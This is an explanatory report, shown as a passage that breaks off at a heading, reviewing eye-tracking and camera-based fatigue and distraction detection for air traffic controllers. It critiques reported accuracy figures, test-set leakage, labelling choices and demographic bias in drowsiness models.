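To interpret gaze data, software divides the surroundings into regions of interest, such as the radar screen, the flight strips or a single aircraft. It also groups the raw readings into fixations, periods when the eyes stay nearly still. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues, 2025) defines a fixation as gaze that stays within 1 degree for at least 100 milliseconds. The simplest measure of visual distraction is the time since the last fixation on a region that matters.

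NLR, one of EASA's contractors, applied this to individual aircraft in a system for training military controllers. *INSPECT* (Bellucci, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) counts an aircraft as observed if the trainee's gaze has rested on it or its label for 150 milliseconds within the last 30 seconds. The trainee's "perception" score is the percentage of aircraft under their control that meet this test. The instructor's copy of the radar screen highlights the labels of those that don't.

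INSPECT uses the order of fixations to distinguish repeated rounds of the traffic in a fixed order, back-and-forth looks between two aircraft, and "tunneling", in which the trainee looks at no more than two aircraft for at least 45 seconds. Everything else is classed as having no clear pattern, but a controller in that category may be working normally, for example looking away to accept a call or use the touch display.

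Bellucci and colleagues compared a session with a distracted beginner to one with an undisturbed instructor. The beginner's score often fell below 50 percent, while the instructor's was steadier. Experience, distractions and traffic context all differed, so the researchers draw no conclusion about the cause, and they have not yet validated the measures. Their tracker covered only one monitor, and its four infrared cameras took considerable effort to calibrate.

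The spread of gaze is harder to interpret. *An Eye Tracking Based Framework for Safety Improvement of Offshore Operations* cites flight-simulator research that used the spread as a sign of workload, and other research in which eye movements became more structured as tasks got harder. Navia and colleagues found that people spent more time looking inside their own sector when the airspace was more complex. A narrow gaze can therefore mean someone is working hard on a difficult problem. Most of this research took place in simulators, although one team recorded gaze and workload in eight controllers during live operations.

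Software also needs a baseline for normal scanning, which probably changes with experience. Entry Point North (2026), a training academy for controllers, is working with the Swedish air traffic provider LFV to study how students scan a radar screen and how their scanning develops with experience. The project could show whether an unusual scan reflects distraction or inexperience.

Commercial training products are moving the same way. AIN (2025) reported that Adacel is adding Smart Eye's eye tracking to its controller-training simulator. An earlier Swedish project went beyond training. Its researchers built a prototype that used eye tracking to evaluate controllers' health and performance in real time, and an algorithm for allocating sectors to them, according to a summary from Sweden's innovation agency (Vinnova, *OP-TRACK-DXB*).

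### The EU rule for distracted drivers

Road vehicle law already requires warnings based on a driver's gaze. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) sets rules for distraction warnings in new vehicles, which have been required since 7 July 2024. A GlobalAutoRegs entry, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU regulation.

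The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). The compulsory warning covers looking down, at a phone in the lap for instance. It applies to the area more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, excluding by default the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. How long the driver may look there depends on speed:

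| Speed | Time before a warning | Time in difficult conditions | Distance covered before the normal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 s | up to 5 s | 49 m at 50 km/h |
| 20 km/h or more | 6 s | up to 7.5 s | 33 m at 20 km/h |

Difficult conditions are those that affect the system but remain within limits the manufacturer has declared. A very short glance up does not reset the timer. The system must warn drivers visually and with a sound or vibration, and drivers can switch it off. It must not identify the driver, and it may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function. This restriction is sensible because gaze can reveal more about a person than whether they are paying attention.

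In the official spot check, a test driver looks at points such as a knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. By default, this driver has no facial hair and wears no glasses, hat or mask. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence of how well the system works for someone with reflective glasses, though manufacturers must separately document tests with a representative range of drivers.

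The rule would work badly in a control room. A keyboard 45 cm below eye level and 50 cm away is 42 degrees down, so a controller who typed for four seconds would set off the faster alarm. A controller who turned 60 degrees to talk to a colleague would set off no compulsory alarm, however long they talked. That conversation might also be part of the job, such as coordinating the handover of an aircraft.

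Controllers divide their attention between several screens, other people and, in a tower, the view through the window, whereas a driver mainly watches one road, which demands more attention as speed rises. How long a controller can safely look away depends on the traffic. Thirty seconds may be harmless in an empty sector at night but far too long when two aircraft are converging. Sensible limits on looking away would have to use live traffic data, radio calls and the controller's current task, none of which a face camera provides.

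### Looking at a conflict without noticing it

Even perfect gaze tracking cannot show that someone has understood what they are looking at. People often miss a plainly visible event while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014) reports an experiment in which 84 infantry personnel and 87 civilians monitored security video. Two-thirds missed an obvious, continuing event in the part of the scene they were attending to. When the event had nothing to do with their task, 79 percent missed it.

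Professional experience may reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which about 58 percent of police trainees and 33 percent of experienced officers missed a gun on the dashboard.

*Eye Behavior During Multiple Object Tracking and Multiple Identity Tracking* describes a similar result from an air traffic task. Fourteen untrained people looked for conflicts among 14 moving targets. They did not fixate significantly more often on the targets they identified as in conflict than on the others. Counting fixations would therefore not have revealed which conflicts they had noticed.

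Navia and colleagues' experiment is more informative because it connects gaze with action. Twenty-four students with no controller experience practised for an hour and then managed simulated traffic, including two scripted conflicts that the researchers examined in detail. In the easy one, two aircraft would come too close after 140 seconds. Students who failed to prevent this had looked at the aircraft less and did not intervene, which suggests they never detected the problem. In the difficult one, students had 240 seconds to separate three aircraft. Those who failed had looked at the aircraft for a long time but had not done enough to separate them.

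A gaze monitor might have caught the first kind of failure, but in the second it would have rated the controller as very attentive. Licensed controllers may behave differently from students, and two conflicts are a small sample, but the result is a serious problem for any system that treats looking as proof of awareness.

### Comparing gaze with where attention is needed

A better system would compare where people look with where they need to look. MIT researchers tried this for pilots with Air-Guardian, described in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention* (Yin, Chahine and colleagues, 2022). They trained a neural network to fly a simulated aircraft by imitating two hours of expert flying. They then calculated a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influence the network's output. An eye tracker measured where the pilot was looking.

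The software reduces the saliency map to a single point, its weighted centre:

d = Σ wx / Σ w

Each pixel's position x counts in proportion to its weight w. If the pilot's gaze is further from this point than a set threshold, the guardian takes control. (The paper's equation prints the inequality the other way round, but its text makes the intended rule clear.)

Six people untrained in the task each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without. Collisions fell from 46 percent without it to 23 percent with it. The study did not test a guardian that took over at random moments or flew all the time, so some or all of the benefit may have come from handing control to a network trained on expert flying, rather than from using gaze to decide when to do so.

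Yin and colleagues also had six people steer a real drone towards a red chair. With the guardian, the drone's top speed fell by about 29 percent and its largest deviation from the straight path by about 17 percent. The first of the drone tests used the saliency map of a network that imitated a pilot instead of the pilot's measured gaze, so these flights are weaker evidence for eye tracking.

The method would need major changes to work for radar. A single centre works because the guardian's network mostly highlights one goal, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a network with many highlights would need other measures. If two equally important aircraft were at opposite edges of a radar screen, the weighted centre would fall in the empty space between them. It is also uncertain where a controller should look during a conflict. *Attention Distribution While Detecting Conflicts between Converging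 Objects* cites an experiment in which students looked back and forth between two converging aircraft more than towards the point where they would meet, but the experiment used a single scenario and a fairly inaccurate tracker.

Air-Guardian also does not resolve the main objection, which is that a pilot can look at the right place without noticing the danger. The pilot's gaze then matches the guardian's focus, so the guardian does not intervene. Yin and colleagues accept that their system cannot guarantee safety unless it also checks the pilot's control inputs when the two match.

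In control rooms, flight data can indicate where attention is needed without a saliency map. INSPECT projects aircraft paths up to 20 minutes ahead to find likely conflicts, then checks whether and when the trainee gave an instruction that prevented them. Gaze tracking could also show whether the trainee had looked at both aircraft, which might allow a system to give controllers fewer reminders about conflicts they are already watching.

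There is some evidence that guidance of this kind can help at a console. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), visual cues based on real-time eye tracking improved the performance of military commanders in a simulated drone command centre, and 88 percent of them did not notice the cues. But the software would still have to work out why a controller has given no instruction. A controller who has looked several times at two converging aircraft without saying anything may have missed the conflict, or may be waiting for the right moment to turn one of them.

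## How measurements become a fatigue score, and how far test accuracy can be trusted

To produce a fatigue score, software summarises measurements of eyelid opening, head angle and gaze over a period, compares the summary with what is normal for the person, and applies either a hand-written rule or a model trained on examples. Developers often report accuracies above 95 percent, but most of these figures are for an easier task than recognising a tired controller.

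### Time windows and personal baselines

For each period, called a time window, the software calculates a few features, such as the share of time with closed eyes, the longest closure, the average blink duration and the number of nods. Windows usually overlap. A one-minute window that moves forward ten seconds at a time gives a new score every ten seconds, but each score shares five-sixths of its data with the previous one.

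Normal measurements vary a lot between people. The system in *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (Sawant, Kamble and colleagues, 2025) counts an eye as closed when its height-to-width ratio falls below about 0.25. If an operator's open eyes measured 0.24, the system would count them as closed and give false alarms all night.

A personal baseline avoids this. In *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues, 2026), the driver sits for five seconds with eyes open and mouth closed. The software then sets the eye threshold at 75 percent of the driver's average eye ratio and the yawning threshold at 140 percent of the average mouth ratio. A driver whose eye ratio averages 0.32 gets a threshold of 0.24, and one who averages 0.24 gets 0.18.

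For features such as blink duration, a common approach is to express each reading as a distance from the person's own average:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the current value, m is the person's average when alert, and s is the standard deviation, or how much the person's values normally vary. If a controller's blinks usually last 0.20 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.03, a window averaging 0.29 seconds gives a z of 3, which is very unusual. For a colleague with an average of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the same window gives a z of 0.5, which is within the normal range.

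A baseline can also hide fatigue. The 17 controllers in the signal-detection study seemed somewhat impaired before their shifts began, so a baseline recorded at the start of duty might have treated tiredness as normal. *Comprehensive Measurement and Evidential Evaluation of Driver Drowsiness and Alertness Warning System* (2026) describes a system that keeps updating its reference for the driver's eye opening and adjusts the threshold to match, which helps when the light or the seat changes. But if a controller's eye opening fell slowly from 0.32 to 0.26 over a night and the reference fell with it, a threshold set at 75 percent of the reference would drop from 0.24 to 0.195. As the controller got sleepier, their eyes would have to close further to cross the threshold. A baseline from several rested shifts would be safer, but the provider would have to store a profile of each controller's face.

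### Rules, trained models and memory

The simplest score is a fixed rule. The system from Sawant's team sounds an alarm when the eye ratio stays below the threshold for a set number of consecutive frames. Anyone can inspect such a rule, and a supervisor can tell a controller exactly why the alarm sounded. Fixed rules are awkward to apply when the evidence is mixed, for example when blinks are slow but the head is steady and the eyes never stay closed for long.

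To build a trained model instead, developers collect many examples, label each as fatigued or not, and have software adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. A random forest, one popular type, builds many decision trees from random parts of the data and takes their majority answer. A convolutional neural network (CNN) learns directly from images which visual patterns go with each label. In their basic forms, both classify each window or image separately.

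A recurrent network goes through a sequence in order and carries a memory from one step to the next. The usual kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It updates each cell of its memory like this:

c(now) = f × c(before) + i × g

The forget gate f, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The input gate i sets how much of the new information g to add. The network recalculates both gates at every step, using weights it learned in training.

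Suppose training has produced a cell that adds 1 to its memory for each second the eyes are closed and resets to 0 when they open. The cell reaches 3 during a three-second closure but never gets above 1 during three separate one-second closures, even though the total time closed and PERCLOS are the same. A real network has many cells, and few have such a clear meaning.

An LSTM does not need fatigue labels. *Detecting Anomalous Behaviors of Air Traffic Controllers in Time Series* (2020) trained a separate network for each controller on that person's facial expressions, head movements and blinks. The network predicts the next few seconds of behaviour from the past few, and the software flags an anomaly when the real behaviour differs from the prediction. This compares controllers only with their own usual behaviour, but they may depart from it for reasons other than fatigue, such as having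 to jump up and deal with an emergency.

Attention models do not depend on a memory carried step by step. They compare all moments in a window directly and give each one a weight:

weight of moment t = exp(score of t) / sum of exp(score) over all moments

The model learns how to score each moment, converts the scores to weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the information from every moment. Scores of 0, 0 and 2 for three moments give weights of about 11, 11 and 79 percent. A slow eyelid closure 40 seconds ago can therefore account for most of the result, while an LSTM would have to retain information about it through every step since.

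### Scoring controllers' faces and voices

Controllers speak as part of their job, so researchers can combine voice recordings with video. *On Fatigue Detection for Air Traffic Controllers Based on Fuzzy Fusion* (2022) reports an experiment with 14 controllers at China's Southwest Air Traffic Management Bureau. The software extracted facial features, including how often the mouth opened, and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients from the voice. These coefficients compactly describe how a sound's energy is spread over high and low tones, on a scale close to human hearing.

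The researchers combined these features by stacking, in which several models each make an estimate and another model learns how much weight to give each one. The combination reached an accuracy of 97 percent, compared with 92 percent for the best single model and 88 percent for the best earlier method. The gain is plausible because a cold may change the voice and glare may hide the eyes, but the two problems rarely occur together. The value of the 97 percent figure depends on how the researchers decided who was fatigued, and on whether they tested the models on controllers whose data had not been used in training.

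Voice analysis also lacks data when it matters most, because a controller alone at night with an empty sector says almost nothing.

*FF-YOLO* (2025) uses only the face and describes in detail how the researchers collected training data from controllers. Ten radar controllers handled light, medium and heavy simulated traffic in the morning, afternoon and evening. The researchers kept one image a second, 53,756 in all, or about 15 hours of work. After each task, the controllers filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and other parts of workload.

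The researchers labeled an image "Drowsy" if PERCLOS for that minute was above 30 percent and the controller's workload score was at least 7 out of 10. Of the images, 23 percent (12,577) met both conditions. The researchers wanted to avoid mistaking a moment of inattention for fatigue, and requiring two kinds of evidence makes a mistaken "Drowsy" label less likely.

But controllers can be fatigued when their workload is low. The Brisbane controller fell asleep with almost no traffic. Someone in that position would report a low workload, so this scheme would label every image of their closed eyes "Non-Drowsy". A system trained on these labels learns to detect drooping eyes in overloaded controllers, but not in drowsy controllers on a quiet night shift.

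The PERCLOS half of the label has problems too. The researchers say they use the 80 percent standard, but they count an eye as closed when its ratio is below 0.2. An eye that measures 0.30 when open is only a third closed at 0.2. They also calculated PERCLOS from one image a second, although an earlier eye-tracking study set the minimum at four.

FF-YOLO is a modified version of YOLO, a family of networks that find and classify objects in an image in one pass. Its precision was 83.8 percent, and it detected 73.8 percent of the cases it should have. The first figure in the abstract is higher, at 94.2 percent, but this is the mean average precision, which averages precision over all possible alarm settings, while a control room can use only one setting at a time.

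The researchers also discarded most of the non-fatigued images to make the two classes equal. In the original mix, 23 percent of images showed drowsiness. If the precision and detection rate describe the drowsy class, the network's precision on that mix would be about 61 percent. Drowsy images would probably make up an even smaller share in real work.

An open mouth is poor evidence of a yawn in controllers, because they speak constantly. *FF-YOLO* raises this objection to other systems, including the one that combined face and voice.

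China has since presented the combined approach to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, at a regional meeting in Singapore in August 2025. China's paper, *Improvement Strategies for Fatigue Detection and Management of Air Traffic Controller* (2025), describes an algorithm that combines speech, face and heart rate using cross-attention and multi-head attention. Cross-attention computes its scores by comparing one signal with another, so a slurred instruction can raise the weight of the video from the same few seconds. Multi-head attention runs several such comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

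The design is reasonable, because simply putting the features side by side ignores how the signals relate to each other. But the paper gives no number of participants, no labels and no accuracy, so it provides no evidence that the method works. It also proposes a system that would assess fatigue risk in real time and let units adjust duty schedules according to the result, which shows what a large air traffic provider wants to develop. China submitted the paper for information only, so the meeting did not have to decide anything.

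### Heart rate from skin colour

A camera can estimate heart rate without touching the skin, using a technique called remote photoplethysmography. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, where it absorbs some light and changes the skin's colour too slightly to see. Software averages the colour over the cheeks or forehead in each frame, filters out slow changes in lighting and looks for a regular rhythm. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles a second means 72 beats a minute.

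*Operator Fatigue Detection via Analysis of Physiological Indicators Estimated Using Computer Vision* (Shilov, Othman and Hamoud, 2024) reports an average heart rate error of 6 to 7 beats a minute for the better methods. That may be accurate enough to detect a fright, but the error could hide a slow change of a few beats a minute over a shift. Many fatigue studies rely instead on heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, about as long as many of those differences. Near-infrared cameras, which suit dark radar rooms, don't record colour.

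Shilov's team also tested whether such measurements reveal fatigue. They used 365 videos of three people reading, playing Tetris and taking a test at a computer, and calculated 15 indicators for each minute. The reference measure was each person's mental performance on the Landolt ring test, in which people search rows of broken rings for those with a gap in a given direction.

Sideways tilt of the head was the strongest indicator of fatigue, with a correlation of 0.228, which means that it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in fatigue. The correlation was 0.195 for eye closure and only 0.087 for heart rate. The number of yawns was almost useless as an indicator, with a correlation of 0.012.

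Yet a random forest using all 15 indicators classified 93.89 percent of the test cases correctly, compared with 74 percent for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the indicators with fixed weights. The forest may have found real combinations of indicators that logistic regression cannot represent, but it may also have learned to identify individual recording sessions. Minutes from one session share the same posture and lighting, and probably the same performance score, so a flexible model trained on most of a session can classify the remaining minutes correctly without using any signs of fatigue. Shilov's team set aside 20 percent of the data for testing but do not report keeping all the data from each session or person together in either the training set or the test set.

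The paper also describes adding artificial fatigued cases, made by blending real ones, before it describes splitting the data into training and test sets. If the steps were done in that order, some test cases were blends of training cases.

### What the best results of 2025 and 2026 measured

Results from road-driver research are higher still, but their meaning depends on what each system had to recognise. Sawant's 92 percent accuracy comes from a test with ten users typing at a laptop, and the paper does not report any sleep loss among them. The system had to detect closed eyes and sound an alert. It gave false alarms in 6 percent of instances, mostly when people covered part of their face or looked down, as controllers often do.

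Zaman, Chatterjee and Sharma (2025) report in *Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* that their network reached 99.6 percent accuracy on NTHU, a widely used collection of driver images from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. The 36 people pictured sat on a chair playing a simple driving game and followed guidance on which facial expressions to show. On a smaller collection of images showing closed eyes, open eyes, yawning mouths and mouths that are not yawning, the same network reached 97 percent according to the abstract but 96 percent according to the results table.

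Herath, Abeyrathne and Jayaweera (2025), in *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring*, compared seven versions of YOLO on 3,418 video frames of 18 people. The videos came from a collection that records each person alert, in a state of low vigilance, and drowsy. But the researchers relabelled the frames by eye, counting a frame as drowsy if it showed signs such as a long eye closure or a yawn.

| Study | Reported result | What the software recognised | Test material |
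|---|---|---|---|
| Sawant and colleagues | 92% accuracy | Closed eyes | Ten laptop users |
| Zaman and colleagues | 99.6% accuracy | Guided expressions of drowsiness | 13,312 images from a set of 36 people |
| Zaman and colleagues | 96–97% accuracy | Closed or open eyes, yawning or not | 433 images |
| Herath and colleagues | 98.6% mean average precision | Visible signs such as closed eyes and yawns | Frames from a set of 18 people |
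| Ersoy and colleagues | 99.1% accuracy | Closed or open eyes | Public and own images |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 98.8% accuracy | Yawning or not | Public and own images |

These figures are evidence that software can recognise a closed eye in a reasonable picture, but they don't measure how accurately it detects fatigue. Recognising closed eyes may be enough to calculate PERCLOS, since if 1 percent of the 1,800 frames in a minute are wrong, PERCLOS is off by at most one percentage point. The weak step is inferring fatigue from PERCLOS. In the driving-simulator experiment in Abe's review, PERCLOS did not change after people lost two or four hours of sleep, so even a perfect eye classifier could not have used it to detect the sleep loss.

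The abstract of Ersoy's paper reports that personal thresholds improved accuracy by 2 to 3 percent, but the gains in the paper's tables are smaller. Accuracy rises from 91.70 percent with a general eye threshold to 93.23 percent with a personal one, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The gain for yawning is 1.3 points.

The paper also reports that the general threshold classified 95 percent of closed eyes and 89 percent of open eyes correctly, and that the personal threshold raised accuracy for open eyes to 98.9 percent. It does not discuss the personal threshold's effect on closed eyes, but if both thresholds were tested on the same images, the totals imply that accuracy for closed eyes fell from 95 to about 86 percent. The personal threshold therefore produced fewer false alarms but missed more closures. That trade-off could be good in a control room with a well-rested crew but bad at four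 in the morning, and the average of 93 percent does not show it.

### The same faces in training and test

Many drowsiness studies unintentionally make their tests unfair by pooling all participants' frames and dividing them at random into training and test sets. Frames of the same person end up in both sets, so the model can score well by learning what that person looks like rather than what fatigue looks like. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* calls this identity leakage.

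Suppose a controller wore a blue shirt when tired and a white one when rested. A network that learned to associate that person's blue shirt with drowsiness would pass a test on frames from the same sessions, but could fail the next morning when the controller wore a different shirt. Consecutive frames make the problem worse because they are nearly identical, so the network may be tested on near-copies of its training images.

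The controllers' study may have this problem. FF-YOLO's developers used 60 percent of their images for training, 20 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing, and they do not mention keeping all the images from any one controller, or any one minute, in the same set. If they divided the images at random, 84 percent of the drowsy test images had a neighbour from one second earlier or later in the training set. Herath and colleagues say they split their frames at random, preserving only the balance between awake and drowsy frames. With thousands of frames from 18 people, practically everyone must have appeared in both the training and test sets. Zaman and colleagues tested on a fifth of the NTHU images and do not report keeping any of the 36 people out of training.

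*Challenges of Driver Drowsiness Prediction* (2021), a review, found the same habit in older work. It also found that studies with a baseline or model for each person report better accuracy than studies across people. A personal model is legitimate because a provider could calibrate a system for each controller. But it should be tested on later shifts of the same controllers, not on frames from the shift that supplied the training data.

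A general model should be tested on people whose data weren't used to train it. In *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*, the researchers trained their network ten times, each time leaving out one participant and then testing the network on that person. The average result estimates how well the network would work for a new driver.

Results on the NTHU dataset suggest how much the test method can affect reported accuracy. *Urban Traffic Monitoring and Modeling System* (2020) used 36 videos for training in each of five conditions, such as night driving with glasses, and four separate videos for evaluation. It reported 83 percent accuracy, while Zaman's team reported 99.6 percent. Sawant and colleagues cite 73 percent on the NTHU benchmark for an earlier network. These systems also differ in design and age, so the whole gap can't be attributed to leakage.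 But Zaman's team used a small network with two convolutional layers, and its 48 errors in 13,312 images look more like the result of recognizing familiar recordings than a breakthrough.

A team from the company Catalink ran five publicly available drowsiness models on images from three public driving datasets, and two of the models did little better than random guessing. A control room that bought such a model because of its published accuracy could not know how poorly it performed until it tested the model on its own staff.

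### Whose definition of drowsy

Testing a model on people left out of its training data does not help if the labels are wrong. The model can only learn to reproduce the labels, and its accuracy is how often its output matches them.

Acted drowsiness is the easiest kind to collect and probably the least useful. People acting sleepy close their eyes, yawn and let their heads fall, whereas people who are sleepy and have a job to do often fight to keep their eyes open. *Detecting inter-sectional accuracy differences in driver drowsiness detection algorithms* (2019) notes that the developers of an earlier network found the NTHU labels too unreliable and evaluated it on another dataset instead.

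Datasets of genuinely drowsy people exist, but they are small. *A Realistic Dataset and Baseline Temporal Model for Early Drowsiness Detection* (2019) presents the one that Herath's team later used, in which 60 people filmed themselves on their own phones against different backgrounds. An older dataset, DROZY, has 14 people, all filmed by the same camera in a laboratory. The variety in the newer dataset makes it a harder and better test, although filming yourself on a phone at home is still very different from working at a radar console.

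Self-reports add their own errors to the labels. Under the European survey's cut-off, the Brisbane controller's self-rating of 5 would have been labelled "not critically fatigued" in a training set. Researchers also tend to remove borderline ratings. Wang, Ayas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors*, analysed two datasets with ratings on the nine-point Karolinska scale. They counted 7 and above as drowsy and anything below 6 as awake, which left 6 in neither class. This makes the classes more distinct, but a system used at work must also assess people whose drowsiness is at level 6.

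Wang's team compared four datasets in which people had become tired in different ways, and recorded heart rate, breathing and the skin's electrical activity with sensors on the body. Fatigue after physical exercise was associated with faster breathing, while drowsiness during monotonous driving was associated with slightly slower breathing. A model trained on one kind could therefore misclassify the other as alertness. The odds of being labelled drowsy were also about 12 times as high when the label came from observers or the experimental procedure as when people rated themselves.

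That last figure is unreliable because the datasets differed in participants, equipment and cause of fatigue as well as type of label, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the label. The measurements also came from body sensors, not cameras. But the study offers a good explanation of why a model that does well on one dataset often does badly on another.

Mental fatigue is the main concern for control rooms because a drowsiness detector could miss most people who have it. In the combined analysis, they were much less likely to count as drowsy than people who were sleep-deprived or bored. *Distinguishing sleepiness from mental fatigue* describes a study in which researchers recorded the eye movements, brain waves, heart activity and faces of twenty pilots who monitored displays for 90 minutes. The researchers modelled sleepiness and mental fatigue separately, then combined them into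 one assessment. For controllers, two separate readings might be more useful than the combined one, since a nap helps with sleepiness while a change of task may be enough to relieve mental fatigue.

### Who gets missed

An average can also hide differences between people. In November 2026, *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* by ALFIE, an EU-funded project on ethical AI, set out the results of Catalink's audit. Lamprou and colleagues had already presented the audit at a conference on multimedia indexing.

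The team tested six driver-drowsiness models, the five public ones and one of their own. They ran each model on both the full camera image and a version cropped to the face, making twelve configurations. The test set had about 2,000 images, half of alert drivers and half of drowsy ones. Five annotators labelled every image by perceived ethnicity, perceived gender, glasses and facial hair, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements.

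The team used permutation tests to check whether differences between groups could be due to chance. The software shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The results below include only the differences that passed this test.

| Characteristic | Configurations with a significant gap | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ethnicity | 12 of 12 | African and Middle Eastern drivers most often among the worst served |
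| Perceived gender | 8 of 12 | Men detected better in 7 |
| Glasses | 10 of 12 | Wearers detected worse in 9 |
| Facial hair | 11 of 12 | Bearded drivers detected better in 9 |

The F1 score differed by 27 to 42 points out of 100 between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups. The Middle Eastern group was one of the largest in the test, so a shortage of test images does not explain its poor results. A beard does not make tiredness easier to see, so the team suspects that the advantage for beards comes from shortcut learning, in which a model picks up an accidental pattern in its training images. For example, if most of the bearded men in a training set happened to be drowsy, the model could learn to treat a beard as a sign of drowsiness.

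One model missed 31 percent of drowsy women and 15 percent of drowsy men, a gap that its overall accuracy did not show. Ranking the models by average fairness was also unhelpful, because the two top-ranked models were close to random guessing and performed equally badly for everyone.

These gaps are large, but the audit has limits. It used still images, so it provides little evidence about systems that track blinks and eye closures over time. It tested models for drivers, most of them public, and a commercial system may do better. Annotators judged ethnicity and gender by appearance. The images also came from three datasets with different cameras and lighting. If one ethnic group appeared mostly in one dataset, some of the gap may come from differences between the datasets rather than between the faces.

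F1 also combines two kinds of error that would affect controllers differently. Missed fatigue leaves a controller unprotected, while false alarms could repeatedly get an alert controller sent off duty.

The problem is unlikely to be an accident of this test, because other research has found similar ones. Grzelak and Brandao had already audited a drowsiness detector by gender and ethnicity, and traced errors to covered faces, facial hair and skin tone. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026), one gaze-estimation model's typical error was about 26 percent higher for the Afro-American group than for the Caucasian group. The order was reversed for another, much less accurate model, so nobody can assume which group a given product will serve worst.

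More varied training data should help but may not be enough. In a July 2026 talk, Lamprou, Christodoulou and Avgerinakis described their roughly 57,000 training images as diverse in race, gender and recording conditions, but their model still had a large gap between ethnic groups in the audit. Stakeholders told the British transport laboratory TRL that camera systems had improved greatly within two or three years, partly because of more data. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* reports that making them work for all drivers is still hard.

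A provider would struggle to check this on its own staff. It would need about 105 independent cases of real drowsiness in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as 31 percent versus 15 percent. The whole European survey recorded only 63 duties with critical fatigue.

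## What trials with working operators found

Photographs and acted yawns are easier to analyse than footage from a night shift, when operators turn to colleagues, read, talk and try to stay awake. A few teams have tested eye measurements on working controllers and train drivers, but the trials were small and several lost much of their data.

### Twenty controllers on the most tiring shifts

As part of the EASA fatigue study, researchers from NLR and Welbees used eye trackers in the operations rooms and towers of five European providers. In the main report, they described the link between eye closure and tiredness as significant but did not give its size. *Results and implications of objective fatigue and performance measurements* (Marsman, Bos and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure, which is small.

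The team measured 20 volunteer controllers on ten shifts chosen as likely to be the most tiring, based on expert judgment and two biomathematical models. Twelve of the controllers worked nights. The researchers fitted two workstations with infrared trackers made by Smart Eye, and NLR asked participants to stay at these workstations for much of the shift. About once an hour, the controllers rated their fatigue, sleepiness and workload. They also took a three-minute psychomotor vigilance test before and after the shift.

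For each rating, the researchers examined a ten-minute slice of eye data, taken from just before the rating if possible. They kept the longest unbroken stretch in which the tracker had a good view, and discarded the slice if that stretch lasted less than a minute. This left 106 of 123 slices. The usable stretch averaged only 43 percent of the ten minutes, mainly because the tracker could not find the eyes, for instance when the controller looked away from the screen. This selection favours moments when a controller sits facing the display, so the results might completely miss a controller whose head had dropped.

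| Measures compared | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue rating and sleepiness rating | 0.80 | below 0.001 |
| Fatigue rating and PERCLOS (eyes at least 70% closed) | 0.24 | 0.017 |
| Sleepiness rating and PERCLOS (at least 70% closed) | 0.20 | 0.041 |
| Sleepiness rating and PERCLOS (at least 80% closed) | 0.20 | 0.042 |
| Either rating and blink duration or blink rate | Not significant | |
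| Either rating and reaction-time results | Not significant | |

Scores on the two questionnaires correlate strongly with each other but only weakly with the tracker's measurements. Eye closure (PERCLOS) has a correlation of 0.24 with the fatigue ratings, so it accounts for about 6 percent of their variation, which is too little to tell how tired a controller felt.

The evidence for even this weak link is uncertain. The team compared two ratings with four eye measures, and the usual correction for eight comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The 106 slices also came from only 20 people, and hourly readings from one person tend to resemble each other. Marsman and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this, so the p-values probably understate the uncertainty.

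The researchers offer a reason why the real relationship might be stronger. They chose tiring shifts to see large changes, but the controllers were mostly only moderately tired. Average sleepiness rose from 3.96 to 5.50 on the nine-point scale over a shift, and nobody gave the top rating on either scale. When most ratings fall near the middle, even a good detector may correlate only weakly with them. This is a fair point, but a detector would also encounter moderate tiredness on most nights.

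The team may also have weakened PERCLOS by including ordinary blinks in it. The controllers blinked an average of 13 times a minute for 0.32 seconds each, or about 4 seconds in total, which is 7 percent of the minute. Average PERCLOS was 7.9 percent at the 70 percent criterion and 3.8 percent at the 80 percent criterion. Normal blinking could account for most of those scores and hide any slower closures.

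The weak correlation between the controllers' self-ratings and the eye measurements is poor evidence that either measure is valid. EASA's contractors took it as proof that the self-ratings were valid, while anyone considering buying cameras would want to infer that the eye measurements were. Using each measure to validate the other is circular.

At least two researchers had to spend two to four days at each provider installing the equipment, briefing the controllers, supervising the measurements and packing up. The contractors judged this set-up difficult to use in daily operations, but workable for a short study with outside help.

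### A second analysis with 92 percent accuracy

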